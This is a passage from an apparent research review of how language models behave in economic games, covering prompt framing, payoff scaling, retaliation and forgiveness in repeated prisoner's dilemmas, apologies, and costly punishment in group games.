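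The models' written reasoning fits the view that the prompt decides. In one example, the researchers induced fear in Qwen3-8B and offered it 100 dollars today or 105 dollars tomorrow. It wrote that "the user wants me to pretend to be a human experiencing fear", considered what a frightened person would prefer, and took the 100 dollars. Without the fear instruction, it had said it was indifferent. The model was working out how fear ought to affect the choice, rather than thinking less clearly because of it. Similar reasoning could explain why Wu and colleagues' models punished more when asked to rate their feelings.

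This kind of reasoning can exaggerate human effects. Fear makes people somewhat more cautious about gambling, but Qwen3-4B almost stopped gambling when the prompt described even mild fear. Weaker wording did not reliably reduce the effect. A model prompted to be sad may therefore reject more offers, as sad people do, but the size of the increase may be very different.

### Language and the size of the stakes

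Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten leaves the best choice unchanged for any player who cares only about the payoffs. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices change anyway when the payoffs are rescaled.

Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. At the basic scale, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both refused to cooperate (defected). If only one defected, that player received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompt in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They also told each copy that it was either cooperative or selfish. In total, they ran 10,000 games.

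The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. "Tiny stakes" are the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1.

| Model | Lowest cooperation (%) | Highest cooperation (%) | Persona effect, tiny stakes | Persona effect, larger stakes |
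|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 45 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 68 | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68 | 87 | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40 | 49 | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 91 | −44 | −30 |

Changing only the scale moved cooperation by 8 points for Claude and 64 for Grok. Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another. A study that used a single scale could therefore rank Grok first or last even if its measurements were accurate.

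The personas often had the opposite of the intended effect. At tiny stakes, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues did not identify the cause. One possible cause is the interrogation story, in which a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police by betraying the other suspect. If so, the same persona could have a different effect in a game about sharing money.

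The language of the prompt changed both how much the models cooperated and how strongly they responded to the scale. Within each model, the gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates was about twice as large in some languages as in others. English produced the largest gap in four of the five models. The language that produced the most cooperation differed from model to model, so the results do not show that one language makes models more cooperative.

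Comparisons between languages also do not separate the effect of language from the effect of wording. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties but told the player to maximise a reward, an inconsistency that Han and colleagues kept from the original materials. A model that followed the instruction literally might choose the larger penalty. Comparisons between scales within one language avoid this problem because the wording stayed the same.

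*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same software, compared English and Vietnamese prompts for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. It concluded that prompt language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. It also included a three-player public goods game, but players could not punish one another.

Neither study measures costly punishment, and a fall in cooperation could reflect greed or caution as easily as retaliation. The experiments show that irrelevant numbers can change how a model treats another player, but not that they would change how often the model pays to punish.

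### The layout of the prompt

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, changed the layout of a persona while keeping its meaning the same. The persona told models to be strategic and to maximise their own payoff, and the researchers wrote it as a plain paragraph, a descriptive bulleted list or a table. Two copies of a model, both given the same version, then played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers ran each version 30 times.

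Changing from a paragraph to a list lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 percentage points. A companion study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports almost the same drop, from 98.2 to 23.0 percent. Depending on which format was used, a reader would conclude either that GPT-5.2 is a reliable partner or that it usually defects.

The researchers also changed how the prompt described the game and how it presented earlier rounds. One description used the ordinary labels "cooperate" and "defect", another called the choices "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", and a third emphasised risk. Earlier rounds appeared in either a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The table below shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, using figures from the companion study.

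| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The layout of the persona had a statistically significant effect in every model. The description of the game had one in every model except Gemini, and the record of earlier rounds had one only in GPT-5.2. Moral wording raised cooperation in GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's largest difference between any two of the three layouts was 7.7 points, but the difference between the paragraph and the list was only about 1 point.

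Repeated play accounts for much of the largest effects. When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the opponent's last move, changing the prompt from a paragraph to a list shifted its cooperation by an average of 27 points. The same change shifted its cooperation by 75 points against a copy of itself, where both players had the new layout and each could respond to the other's defections with more of its own. Playing against a copy also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, by 46 and 29 points.

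The 75-point drop is a poor guide to how much layout would change a single decision to reject an offer, because an ultimatum game with one offer has no later rounds in which a small difference can grow. But even a 27-point difference would be enough to make a model look more or less punitive than people in many existing comparisons.

DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern. The change in layout affected it about 9 points more against the programs than against a copy. Its results against a copy were nearly identical across layouts, so a researcher who tested only that setting would underestimate the model's sensitivity to layout.

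A closer test for costly punishment would change only the sanction's name, for instance to "fee" or "deduction", and keep its price and effect the same.

### Why the prompt is not the whole explanation

Framing and circumstances affect people's choices too. Han and colleagues cite research showing that people reverse their choices when the same problem is described differently, and other work showing that the size of the stakes affects human cooperation. People also reject more unfair offers when they are sad. These effects don't mean that people have no attitude to unfairness, since a disposition can depend on circumstances and still belong to the person who has it.

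The comparison is limited because some changes that affect models seem too trivial to matter much to people. It would be surprising if rewriting a paragraph as a list lowered human cooperation by 75 points. Ye and colleagues also address the objection that every research method is sensitive to its details. They agree, but point out that other fields routinely check for this, for example by repeating an analysis under several reasonable assumptions. Studies of models in games rarely include equivalent checks.

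The stronger objection to the view is that models differ under the same prompt. In Li and Shirado's second-party punishment game, GPT-4o rarely punished and Gemini 2.0 Flash always did, given the same scenario. The prompt can't explain that difference. It also can't explain why a new layout shifted GPT-5.2's results by about 76 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 1, because how strongly a model responds to a prompt is a property of the model.

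Han and colleagues' data support this more broadly. They calculated how much of the variation in average cooperation came from the model, the language, the scale and their combinations. Most of it came from the model and from how each model responded to each language. The combination of model and scale explained three times as much variation as scale alone, because a change in scale that raised cooperation in one model often lowered it in another.

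Some tendencies also persist despite large changes to the prompt. Removing the personas from Wu and colleagues' third-party punishment game changed punishment rates only slightly. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B asked less to sell an object than it would pay to buy it, the opposite of what people usually do. Instructions to feel sad or disgusted changed both prices but did not reverse this gap.

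Even a prompt without a persona influences a model, because it describes the rules, names the options and sets the stakes, and the model was trained to interpret such text in a particular way. A single punishment rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Researchers can still compare models by giving them all the same range of prompts and checking which differences remain. A difference that appears at only one scale or in one layout, like Grok's place in the ranking, is weak evidence about the models in general.

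Among these studies, Zakazov and colleagues' ultimatum game comes closest to such a test for costly punishment, because rejecting an offer cost the responder money and all seven models received the same set of personalities. Agreeableness and openness moved every model in the same direction, as expected if the prompt matters. But the models also rejected offers at different rates when the prompt gave them no personality, and the prompt cannot explain that difference. All seven models are now out of date, and the studies here of newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, measured cooperation rather than costly punishment.

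## Retaliation and forgiveness in repeated games

Much of the evidence on newer models comes from repeated games. Because these games last many rounds, a player can harm a partner by no longer cooperating, without paying for a fine. Retaliation is harming a player, or no longer cooperating with them, in response to what they did earlier. Forgiveness is cooperating again after the other player has defected.

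Defecting often earns a player more points, so a selfish player and a vengeful one can make the same moves. Three measurements help tell them apart: how often a model defects right after its partner defects, how many rounds it keeps defecting, and what makes it stop. But a model that defects after 90 percent of its partner's defections is retaliating only if it defects less often after its partner cooperates.

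### How the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation

Most of these studies use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always earns more in the current round, 5 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0, so a selfish player would cooperate only to influence what the partner does in later rounds.

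Three simple strategies serve as benchmarks. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Win-stay lose-shift starts by cooperating, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points, and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

All three defect after a partner's first defection, but they differ in how they stop:

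| Strategy | How long it keeps defecting | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Until the round after the partner cooperates | One act of cooperation |
| Grim trigger | For the rest of the game | Nothing |
| Win-stay lose-shift | As long as the partner cooperates | Another defection by the partner |

In the last row, a win-stay lose-shift player who has just earned 0 switches to defection. If the partner then cooperates, the player earns 5 and keeps defecting.

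The threat of permanent retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. Let d be the chance that the game continues for another round. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates expects

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d ÷ (1 − d)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − d shows that cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1), or one half. At exactly one half, both choices are worth 6 points. Below that, the game is likely to end too soon for the threat to deter defection.

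Tit-for-tat is a weaker deterrent because it forgives. A player can defect once and then return to cooperating, earning 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Cooperating in both rounds is at least as good only if 3 + 3d is at least 5, so d must be at least two thirds. If both players know which round is last, neither threat works on selfish players, just as the threat of punishment fails in a public goods game with a known end.

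### GPT-4 after a single defection

An early experiment gave models a reputation for being unforgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, first released in 2023, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection.

The researchers changed the order and names of the options and expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. Both players cooperated at most 10 percent of the time in every version except two that used coins. New cover stories and longer games did not make GPT-4 forgiving either.

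However, GPT-4's play against this program can't show whether it defected out of revenge or self-interest. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0, so defecting against a partner who cooperates for nine rounds earns 90 points, while cooperating earns 72. The program never retaliated, and GPT-4 knew how many rounds there were. Grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and simple greed would all have produced the same nine defections. Of the strategies above, only tit-for-tat would have started cooperating again.

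A follow-up test favours greed as the explanation. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, including the first, before the other player had defected. They acknowledge that defecting can be the best choice in this setting.

GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes. People also forgive more readily when they know this, although the experiments with people used games with no fixed end. The other player's behaviour stayed the same, so the added sentence in the prompt ended GPT-4's retaliation. The sentence may have made the first defection look accidental, or GPT-4 may have taken it as a hint that the researchers wanted forgiveness.

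### Partners who defect at random

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), released a year after that study first appeared, found gentler behavior with a different kind of opponent. The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model played 100-round games against a partner who cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1 between games. They repeated each game 100 times and told the models to earn as many points as possible in the long run.

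Llama 2 almost never cooperated when its partner defected in 60 percent of rounds or more, but it switched abruptly to cooperating in nearly all rounds as the partner's defection rate fell below about 30 percent. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually, cooperating in 20 to 40 percent of rounds with partners who mostly defected and not cooperating fully even with a partner who always cooperated. Both models often did not retaliate when defections were rare, but they usually retaliated and seldom went back to cooperating when defections were common.

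Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds unless its partner always cooperated, in which case it cooperated almost every time. This resembles grim trigger, a strategy that defects in every round after the partner's first defection. With a partner who cooperates 90 percent of the time, a tit-for-tat player would cooperate in about 90 of 100 rounds, but a grim trigger player would cooperate in only about 10, because the first defection usually comes early. Llama 3 also defected often after its partner had cooperated, so a high rate of defection after its partner defected is weak evidence of retaliation.

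A random partner does not respond to the player's moves, so always defecting earns the most however often the partner defects. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 therefore gave up points by forgiving. Together with Akata and colleagues' results, this shows that the models differed in how much they exploited a partner who could not retaliate, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat one who could.

A model can also forgive because it fails to follow a long game history. When Llama 2 faced a partner who always defected and the prompt contained the whole history, it turned to defection within 5 to 10 rounds, then gradually returned to cooperation and cooperated fully after round 50. When the prompt contained only the last 10 rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favours cooperation and makes poor use of long prompts. They used the 10-round limit for their main tests.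 The amount of history did not affect how much the other two models cooperated.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) later found that more history can have the opposite effect, eroding models' intention to cooperate. It also found that consistently cooperative models often reason about retaliation. In one example, Llama 4 Scout could see only two past rounds of a game in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. It wrote that its partner might retaliate, "potentially starting a downward spiral".

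Studies also define forgiveness differently. Fontana and colleagues lowered a model's score when it kept defecting after its partner returned to cooperation, so their measure depends on how long retaliation lasts. In the persona study by Leon and colleagues, forgiveness is the share of a partner's steals after which the player splits, and retaliation is the share after which the player steals. The two add up to 100 percent, so the second adds no information. Their rule for permanent retaliation, or grim trigger, is also too broad as written. If the partner steals in the final round, there are no later rounds to check, so a session can count as grim trigger even if the player never retaliated.

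### Tournaments between model families

In a tournament, models face many kinds of partner, including some that retaliate. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the first six, OpenAI and Google models played against ten programmed strategies, including the three described above. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash in some of these tournaments and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in others. The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

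Each tournament began with 24 players and had five phases. After each phase, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. To speed this up, the researchers squared each strategy's relative score, so a strategy that scored 10 percent above average grew by about 21 percent before rounding.

The models were told that each round had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of being the last. At 10 or 25 percent, another round is likely enough for either grim trigger or tit-for-tat to deter a selfish player from defecting, but at 75 percent neither strategy can. Unlike Akata and colleagues' ten-round game, these tournaments gave models a selfish reason to cooperate in some conditions and to defect in others.

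The model families behaved differently under identical prompts. Gemini exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against those who defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which hurt them badly among hostile partners. In one tournament Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals, including the OpenAI model. Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation, both after being exploited and after gaining from its own defection, and it still outperformed OpenAI's model head-to-head. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each main condition only once, so a repeat might change which strategies survived. The evidence for the differences in style comes from far more data, nearly 32,000 decisions.

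One of their examples shows how retaliation can result from a misunderstanding. A Gemini model played three rounds against a generous version of tit-for-tat, which forgives 10 percent of defections. It noted that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, and concluded that it should defect. But generous tit-for-tat never defects first, so the opponent's two defections must have been responses to Gemini's own.

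Other researchers ask models to write a complete strategy instead of choosing move by move. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then competed in a simulated population. Retaliation is easier to inspect in a written strategy, which specifies when to defect and when to stop. The main results, however, concern which of these attitudes succeed.

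Both models favoured cooperation overall, and Claude had more trouble writing effective aggressive strategies. Asking the models to criticise and revise their work improved the aggressive strategies but had little effect on the others. Willis and colleagues warn that this revision step could make aggression more viable.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that the preference for cooperation persisted in populations of 12. It also describes later work by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse for the population. Population size or the way successful strategies spread may explain the difference.

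### A betrayal and a repair

To see what ends retaliation, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, interrupted a cooperative market game with a betrayal and then had the offender make amends. They used Google's Gemini Pro. In the game, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In their example, a firm's profit is its output × (15 − total output). If both firms produce 5, each earns 25, and neither can gain by changing its output alone. If both produce only 3.75, each earns about 28.1.

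Two copies of Gemini lowered their output from 5 to 3.75 within five rounds, after one of them cut its output first. In round 6, the researchers raised the opponent's output to 5.625, the most profitable response to 3.75, and Gemini retaliated by raising its own to 5. In round 7, they made the opponent sacrifice profit by cutting its output to 2.5, below the cooperative level of 3.75, and Gemini returned to 3.75. The paper reports each response in the same round as the opponent's move, although the firms are supposed to choose simultaneously, so the timing is unclear.

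Only part of Gemini's retaliation was costly. Its most profitable response to 5.625 was about 4.69, so some increase was in its own interest. Going up to 5 instead of 4.69 reduced its own profit by about 0.1 and the opponent's by about 1.8. That would count as punishment at very low cost, but 5 was also the output from round 1, so Gemini may have just returned to a familiar number.

The evidence of forgiveness is stronger. When the opponent cut its output to 2.5, Gemini could have earned 39.1 by raising its own to 6.25, but it chose 3.75 and earned 32.8.

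Yao and colleagues also estimated how much weight Gemini placed on its opponent's profit in each round. They report a weight of 1 in round 7, equal to the weight on its own profit, but their formula gives 2 for these quantities. Gemini's choices are therefore more reliable evidence than the estimated weights.

The prompt may explain much of this behaviour. The sample cooperative prompt, written for a related bidding game, instructed the model to match an opponent who cooperates and punish one who exploits it. If the market game used similar instructions, Gemini was following a strategy it had been given. The repair came immediately, so the test can't show how long Gemini would have retaliated without it, or whether ordinary cooperation would have been enough to end the retaliation. Gemini raised its output to 4.5 in round 9 and 5.25 in round 10, as a selfish player would when few rounds remain.

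### Apologies and the response of the wronged player

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed test of recent models, examines whether an apology ends retaliation. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 between August and October 2026. In each trial, two copies of one model read the made-up result of a prisoner's dilemma round. Each copy decided whether to apologise and gave a reason. Each then read what the other had written and chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The researchers collected 8,640 trials.

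When only one player had defected, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised if they were the defector and rarely if they were the victim. Claude distinguished the two roles less clearly. Mistral almost always apologised, even when it had cooperated and its partner had defected.

The table shows how often players cooperated in the round after only one player defected (first two columns) or both did (third column). Figures outside brackets are for trials in which the offender apologised or, in the third column, the player in question did. Figures in brackets are for trials without an apology, where the researchers report them. The last two rows show what two simple strategies would do.

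| Player | Wronged player cooperates (%) | Offender cooperates (%) | Player cooperates after both defected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76 (46) | 73 (41) | 79 (51) |
| GPT-5.5 | 66 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 99 | 99 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21 | 48 | 49 (94) |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Even after an apology, the wronged player defected in 24 percent of trials with Claude, 34 percent with GPT-5.5, 54 percent with Gemini and 79 percent with Mistral. None of the models followed either simple strategy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated almost every time after both players had defected, whereas tit-for-tat would have defected again. They cooperated much less often after a partner had exploited them, so their response depended on who was to blame as well as on the partner's last move.

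Ufeoshi and colleagues report that a wronged copy of Claude cooperated 30 percentage points more often when the offender had apologised. But the offenders chose whether to apologise, and Claude's choice depended heavily on what the prompt said about an earlier round. After defecting alone, Claude apologised in about 70 percent of trials if both players had apologised in the earlier round, but in 23 percent if only Claude had. A friendlier history could therefore have made both the apology and the cooperation more likely. Assigning apologies at random would show whether the apology itself increases cooperation.

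A record of past cooperation did more than an apology to end Mistral's retaliation. When the prompt described only the latest round and Mistral was the victim, both copies apologised and then defected in all 30 trials. When the prompt also described an earlier round, they both cooperated in 103 of 480 trials, nearly always because both had cooperated in that earlier round.

A second experiment let apologising players take over some of their victim's penalty. A player who defected alone had a penalty of 0 and the victim had 10, so a transfer of 5 made them equal. GPT-5.5 offered compensation in 29 of 30 trials after defecting alone, averaging 4.4 points, and both copies then cooperated every time. Gemini offered it in only 8 trials, averaging 5 points, and again both copies always cooperated.

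Compensation did not work for the other two models. Claude offered it in 14 of 30 trials, and the wronged copy cooperated in 6 of those. Mistral offered it in all 30, but the wronged copy cooperated only once. The result for GPT-5.5 is less conclusive than it looks, because only one trial lacked compensation, which left almost nothing for comparison.

The penalties also appear to matter. Under the grim trigger formula, players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 33 percent in the standard version of the game, 25 percent in the mild version and 62.5 percent in the harsh version. In the second experiment, Claude and Mistral cooperated less after apologising in the harsh version, as a player who weighed future retaliation would.

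Some apparent retaliation may have come from confusing the two options. The prompts called cooperation "Option B" and defection "Option A", but in several messages, models proposed that both players choose Option A as a way to cooperate. A wronged player who made this mistake would appear to retaliate when it was trying to restore cooperation. One wronged copy of Gemini did understand the options and made a conditional threat: "If you keep choosing OptionA, I will have to switch to OptionA." It asked for mutual cooperation in the same message, and both players then cooperated.

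Each trial ended after one choice, so the experiment measures the chance of retaliation but not its length.

### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

In longer games, a model can become stuck. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model from 2025. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five programs, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70 percent chance of another round, just high enough to make steady cooperation the best response to tit-for-tat.

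Against tit-for-tat, the model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. Over the same period, the probability it assigned to the correct description of its opponent fell from 0.56 to 0.43. As mutual defections accumulated in the history, the model increasingly identified its opponent as one that always defects.

This is the mistake Gemini made in Payne and Alloui-Cros's example, repeated over a whole game. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the mutual defection must have started with the model's own defection. One act of cooperation would have ended it. At a 70 percent chance of another round, a player in mutual defection with tit-for-tat can expect about 3.3 points from continuing to defect and 7 from cooperating from then on, even though the first round of cooperation earns nothing.

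Reasoning made the mistake worse. The model gave the best move against tit-for-tat a probability of 0.71 before it reasoned and 0.35 afterward. In 94.6 percent of the rounds in which it ended with the wrong idea of this opponent, it had reached the right one earlier. In round 17 of one game, it first considered tit-for-tat, then dwelt on the idea that its opponent was trying to punish or exploit it, and defected.

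Revenge is a poor explanation for most of the model's defections. In the last ten rounds against a partner who always cooperated, its probability of defecting was 0.98, higher than against tit-for-tat. The model had learned that this partner would not retaliate and exploited its cooperation.

The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a method that estimates which words it is close to producing. They divided each piece of reasoning into 40 parts and looked for words such as "punish" and "retaliate". These words appeared in 70 percent of the parts when the partner played tit-for-tat and 74 percent when the partner played randomly, compared with 56 percent when the partner always defected and 59 percent when the partner always cooperated. In 71 percent of rounds, the words appeared internally but never in the written reasoning.

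The pattern suggests that the model represents punishment more strongly when its partner's moves vary. It can't show whether the model was planning to punish or expecting punishment, and the words were common even with partners who never responded to it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test whether suppressing this activity changed the model's choices, which would show whether these internal signals help cause the defections.

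### Models that barely respond to their partners

If fear of retaliation keeps a player cooperative, that player should cooperate less when partners change every round, since a wronged partner will not meet them again. In an experiment reported in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 percent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing partners. Most of the models did not show this drop. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi rose from 28 to 50 percent. The prospect of retaliation is probably not what makes these models cooperate.

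*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a group game where they had a clear reason to stop cooperating. Six players with 40 units each had ten rounds to put a total of 120 units into a shared pool. If they fell short, they might lose everything they had kept. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B each played with five programmed partners who never contributed. One player couldn't reach 120 alone, so every unit the model contributed was wasted, and it could see this from its partners' record.

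None of the five models consistently responded by contributing nothing. The standard prompt may have encouraged them to continue, because it stated that the group "must" reach the target and did not include an instruction to protect their own payoff. Contributing to a hopeless pool is also weak evidence of forgiveness, because most of the models contributed about the same amount when there was no risk of loss, which suggests a fixed habit.

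## Whether punishment helps groups of models cooperate

In Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, punishment raised contributions because players mostly punished low contributors, who gave more in the next round. Groups of models might punish the wrong players, and the punished players might not change, because many models barely respond to their partners. Higher contributions benefit the group only if they add more to its earnings than punishment removes.

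In most experiments on models so far, groups contributed or earned less when players could pay to punish. In the two cases where the option appeared to help, the groups hardly ever used it.

### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all now long out of date. Groups of 12 copies of one model played a donor game. Each player starts with 10 units and plays 12 rounds, each with a new, randomly chosen partner. In each round, one player, the donor, gives up any number of units, and the other, the recipient, receives twice that number. Players alternate between the two roles. Because the same two players never meet again, a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour. But each donor sees how much the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, so a generous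 player can earn a reputation that later donors reward.

After each game the six richest players move on to the next generation. Six new copies read the survivors' strategies and write their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran five simulations of ten generations each for every model. Without punishment, only Claude's average resources grew over the generations.

In a second version, donors could also spend x units to remove 2x from the recipient. Each generation played its game twice, with six pairs in each of the 12 rounds, so five runs contain 7,200 encounters. The third column gives approximate counts, calculated from the reported rates and that total.

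| Model | Encounters with punishment (%) | Approximate count | Final resources with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 4 | Rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.65 | 119 | Changed little |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29 | 1,029 | Fell |

Gemini lost units because each punishment destroys 3x units in total. Units lost early also reduce later growth, because the group grows richer only through donations and players can't donate units they have lost. If every donor always gave everything, the average would reach 30,720 units by the last round.

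Claude's gain is harder to explain, because about four punishments in 7,200 encounters can't have disciplined many free riders. If the option to punish helped, it must have worked as a threat. The prompt that introduced the option also reminded each donor that others might punish it, which could have led Claude to write more generous strategies. Claude also had a cheaper way to deal with stingy players than paying to fine them. Its strategies set donations by formulas that gave less to recipients who had given little.

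Chance is another possible explanation. Without punishment, Claude's cooperation grew in the three of five runs where the first generation gave away at least half of its resources on average. It did not grow in the two runs that started at 44 and 47 percent. With punishment, Vallinder and Hughes saw substantial improvement in more of the runs. But if cooperation has a 60 percent chance of growing in each run, it will grow in at least four of five runs about a third of the time, even if the option to punish has no effect. Researchers could test this by running many more games. They could also warn donors about punishment without letting anyone punish, to separate the effect of the threat from that of punishment itself.

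### Contributions fall when models can punish

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a June 2026 working draft by Po Han Teo, stays closer to the human experiments. Teo tested Qwen 2.5, a 2024 family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of the same model played the ten-round public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues used.

The table shows the average contribution in the final round, out of 20 tokens. The last two columns show the targeting slope, which measures how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it contributed. A positive slope means that generous players received more punishment than free riders.

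| Model size (billion parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

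Allowing punishment slightly lowered contributions at every model size, whereas it raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens. The models' contributions could hardly have risen that much, because even the least generous size already gave 8 of its 20 tokens without punishment. People's contributions usually decay over ten rounds and punishment stops the decay, but Teo found that the models' contributions stayed flat or rose without it.

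The prompts may explain why the option to punish did not raise contributions. Teo's appendix prints them in full, and the ones that ask for a contribution never mention that other players can take tokens away. If the models saw nothing else, they had no information about punishment when they decided how much to give. The only possible sign of it was lower earnings than expected in earlier rounds. The human participants knew about the punishment stage from the start. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether the threat of punishment deters models from free riding.

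In August 2026, Bin Tareaf found larger losses with small open models, most of them from other families. The punishment option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. The more a model spent on punishment, the further its contributions tended to fall (rank correlation −0.84). Contributions did not change in the two models that never punished.

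Players may punish more when contributions are already falling, so the correlation does not show that punishment caused the fall. Several models also had little or no room to improve. Without punishment, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B finished by contributing at least 97 percent of the endowment. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell to zero, the problem that punishment solves in human groups.

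At the median spending of 2.5 points per player per round, punishment destroys 10 tokens per player, including the target's losses. Moving from no contributions to full contributions adds only 12 tokens per player in this game, so this much punishment would have used up most of the gain even if it had produced perfect cooperation.

### Whom the models punish

Punishment can backfire when it targets generous players, because it makes contributing more expensive. In Teo's experiment, the 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameter models showed this antisocial pattern over the whole game. The 32 billion model mostly punished low contributors, as people in most cities do, and the 0.5 and 3 billion models showed almost no pattern. Teo treats these results as provisional because the relationship between contributions and punishment also changed considerably with the wording of the prompt.

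Which players a model punished does not predict the size of the losses here. The 3-billion-parameter model punished high and low contributors about equally and had the largest fall in contributions. The 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors and still did not benefit.

Antisocial punishment in people is partly revenge, but Teo argues that in models it is a reflex, because it appears in round 1, before anyone has been punished. This fits the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, whose punishment rose even more steeply with contributions in round 1, but not the 7-billion-parameter model, which first punished low contributors and only later punished high contributors.

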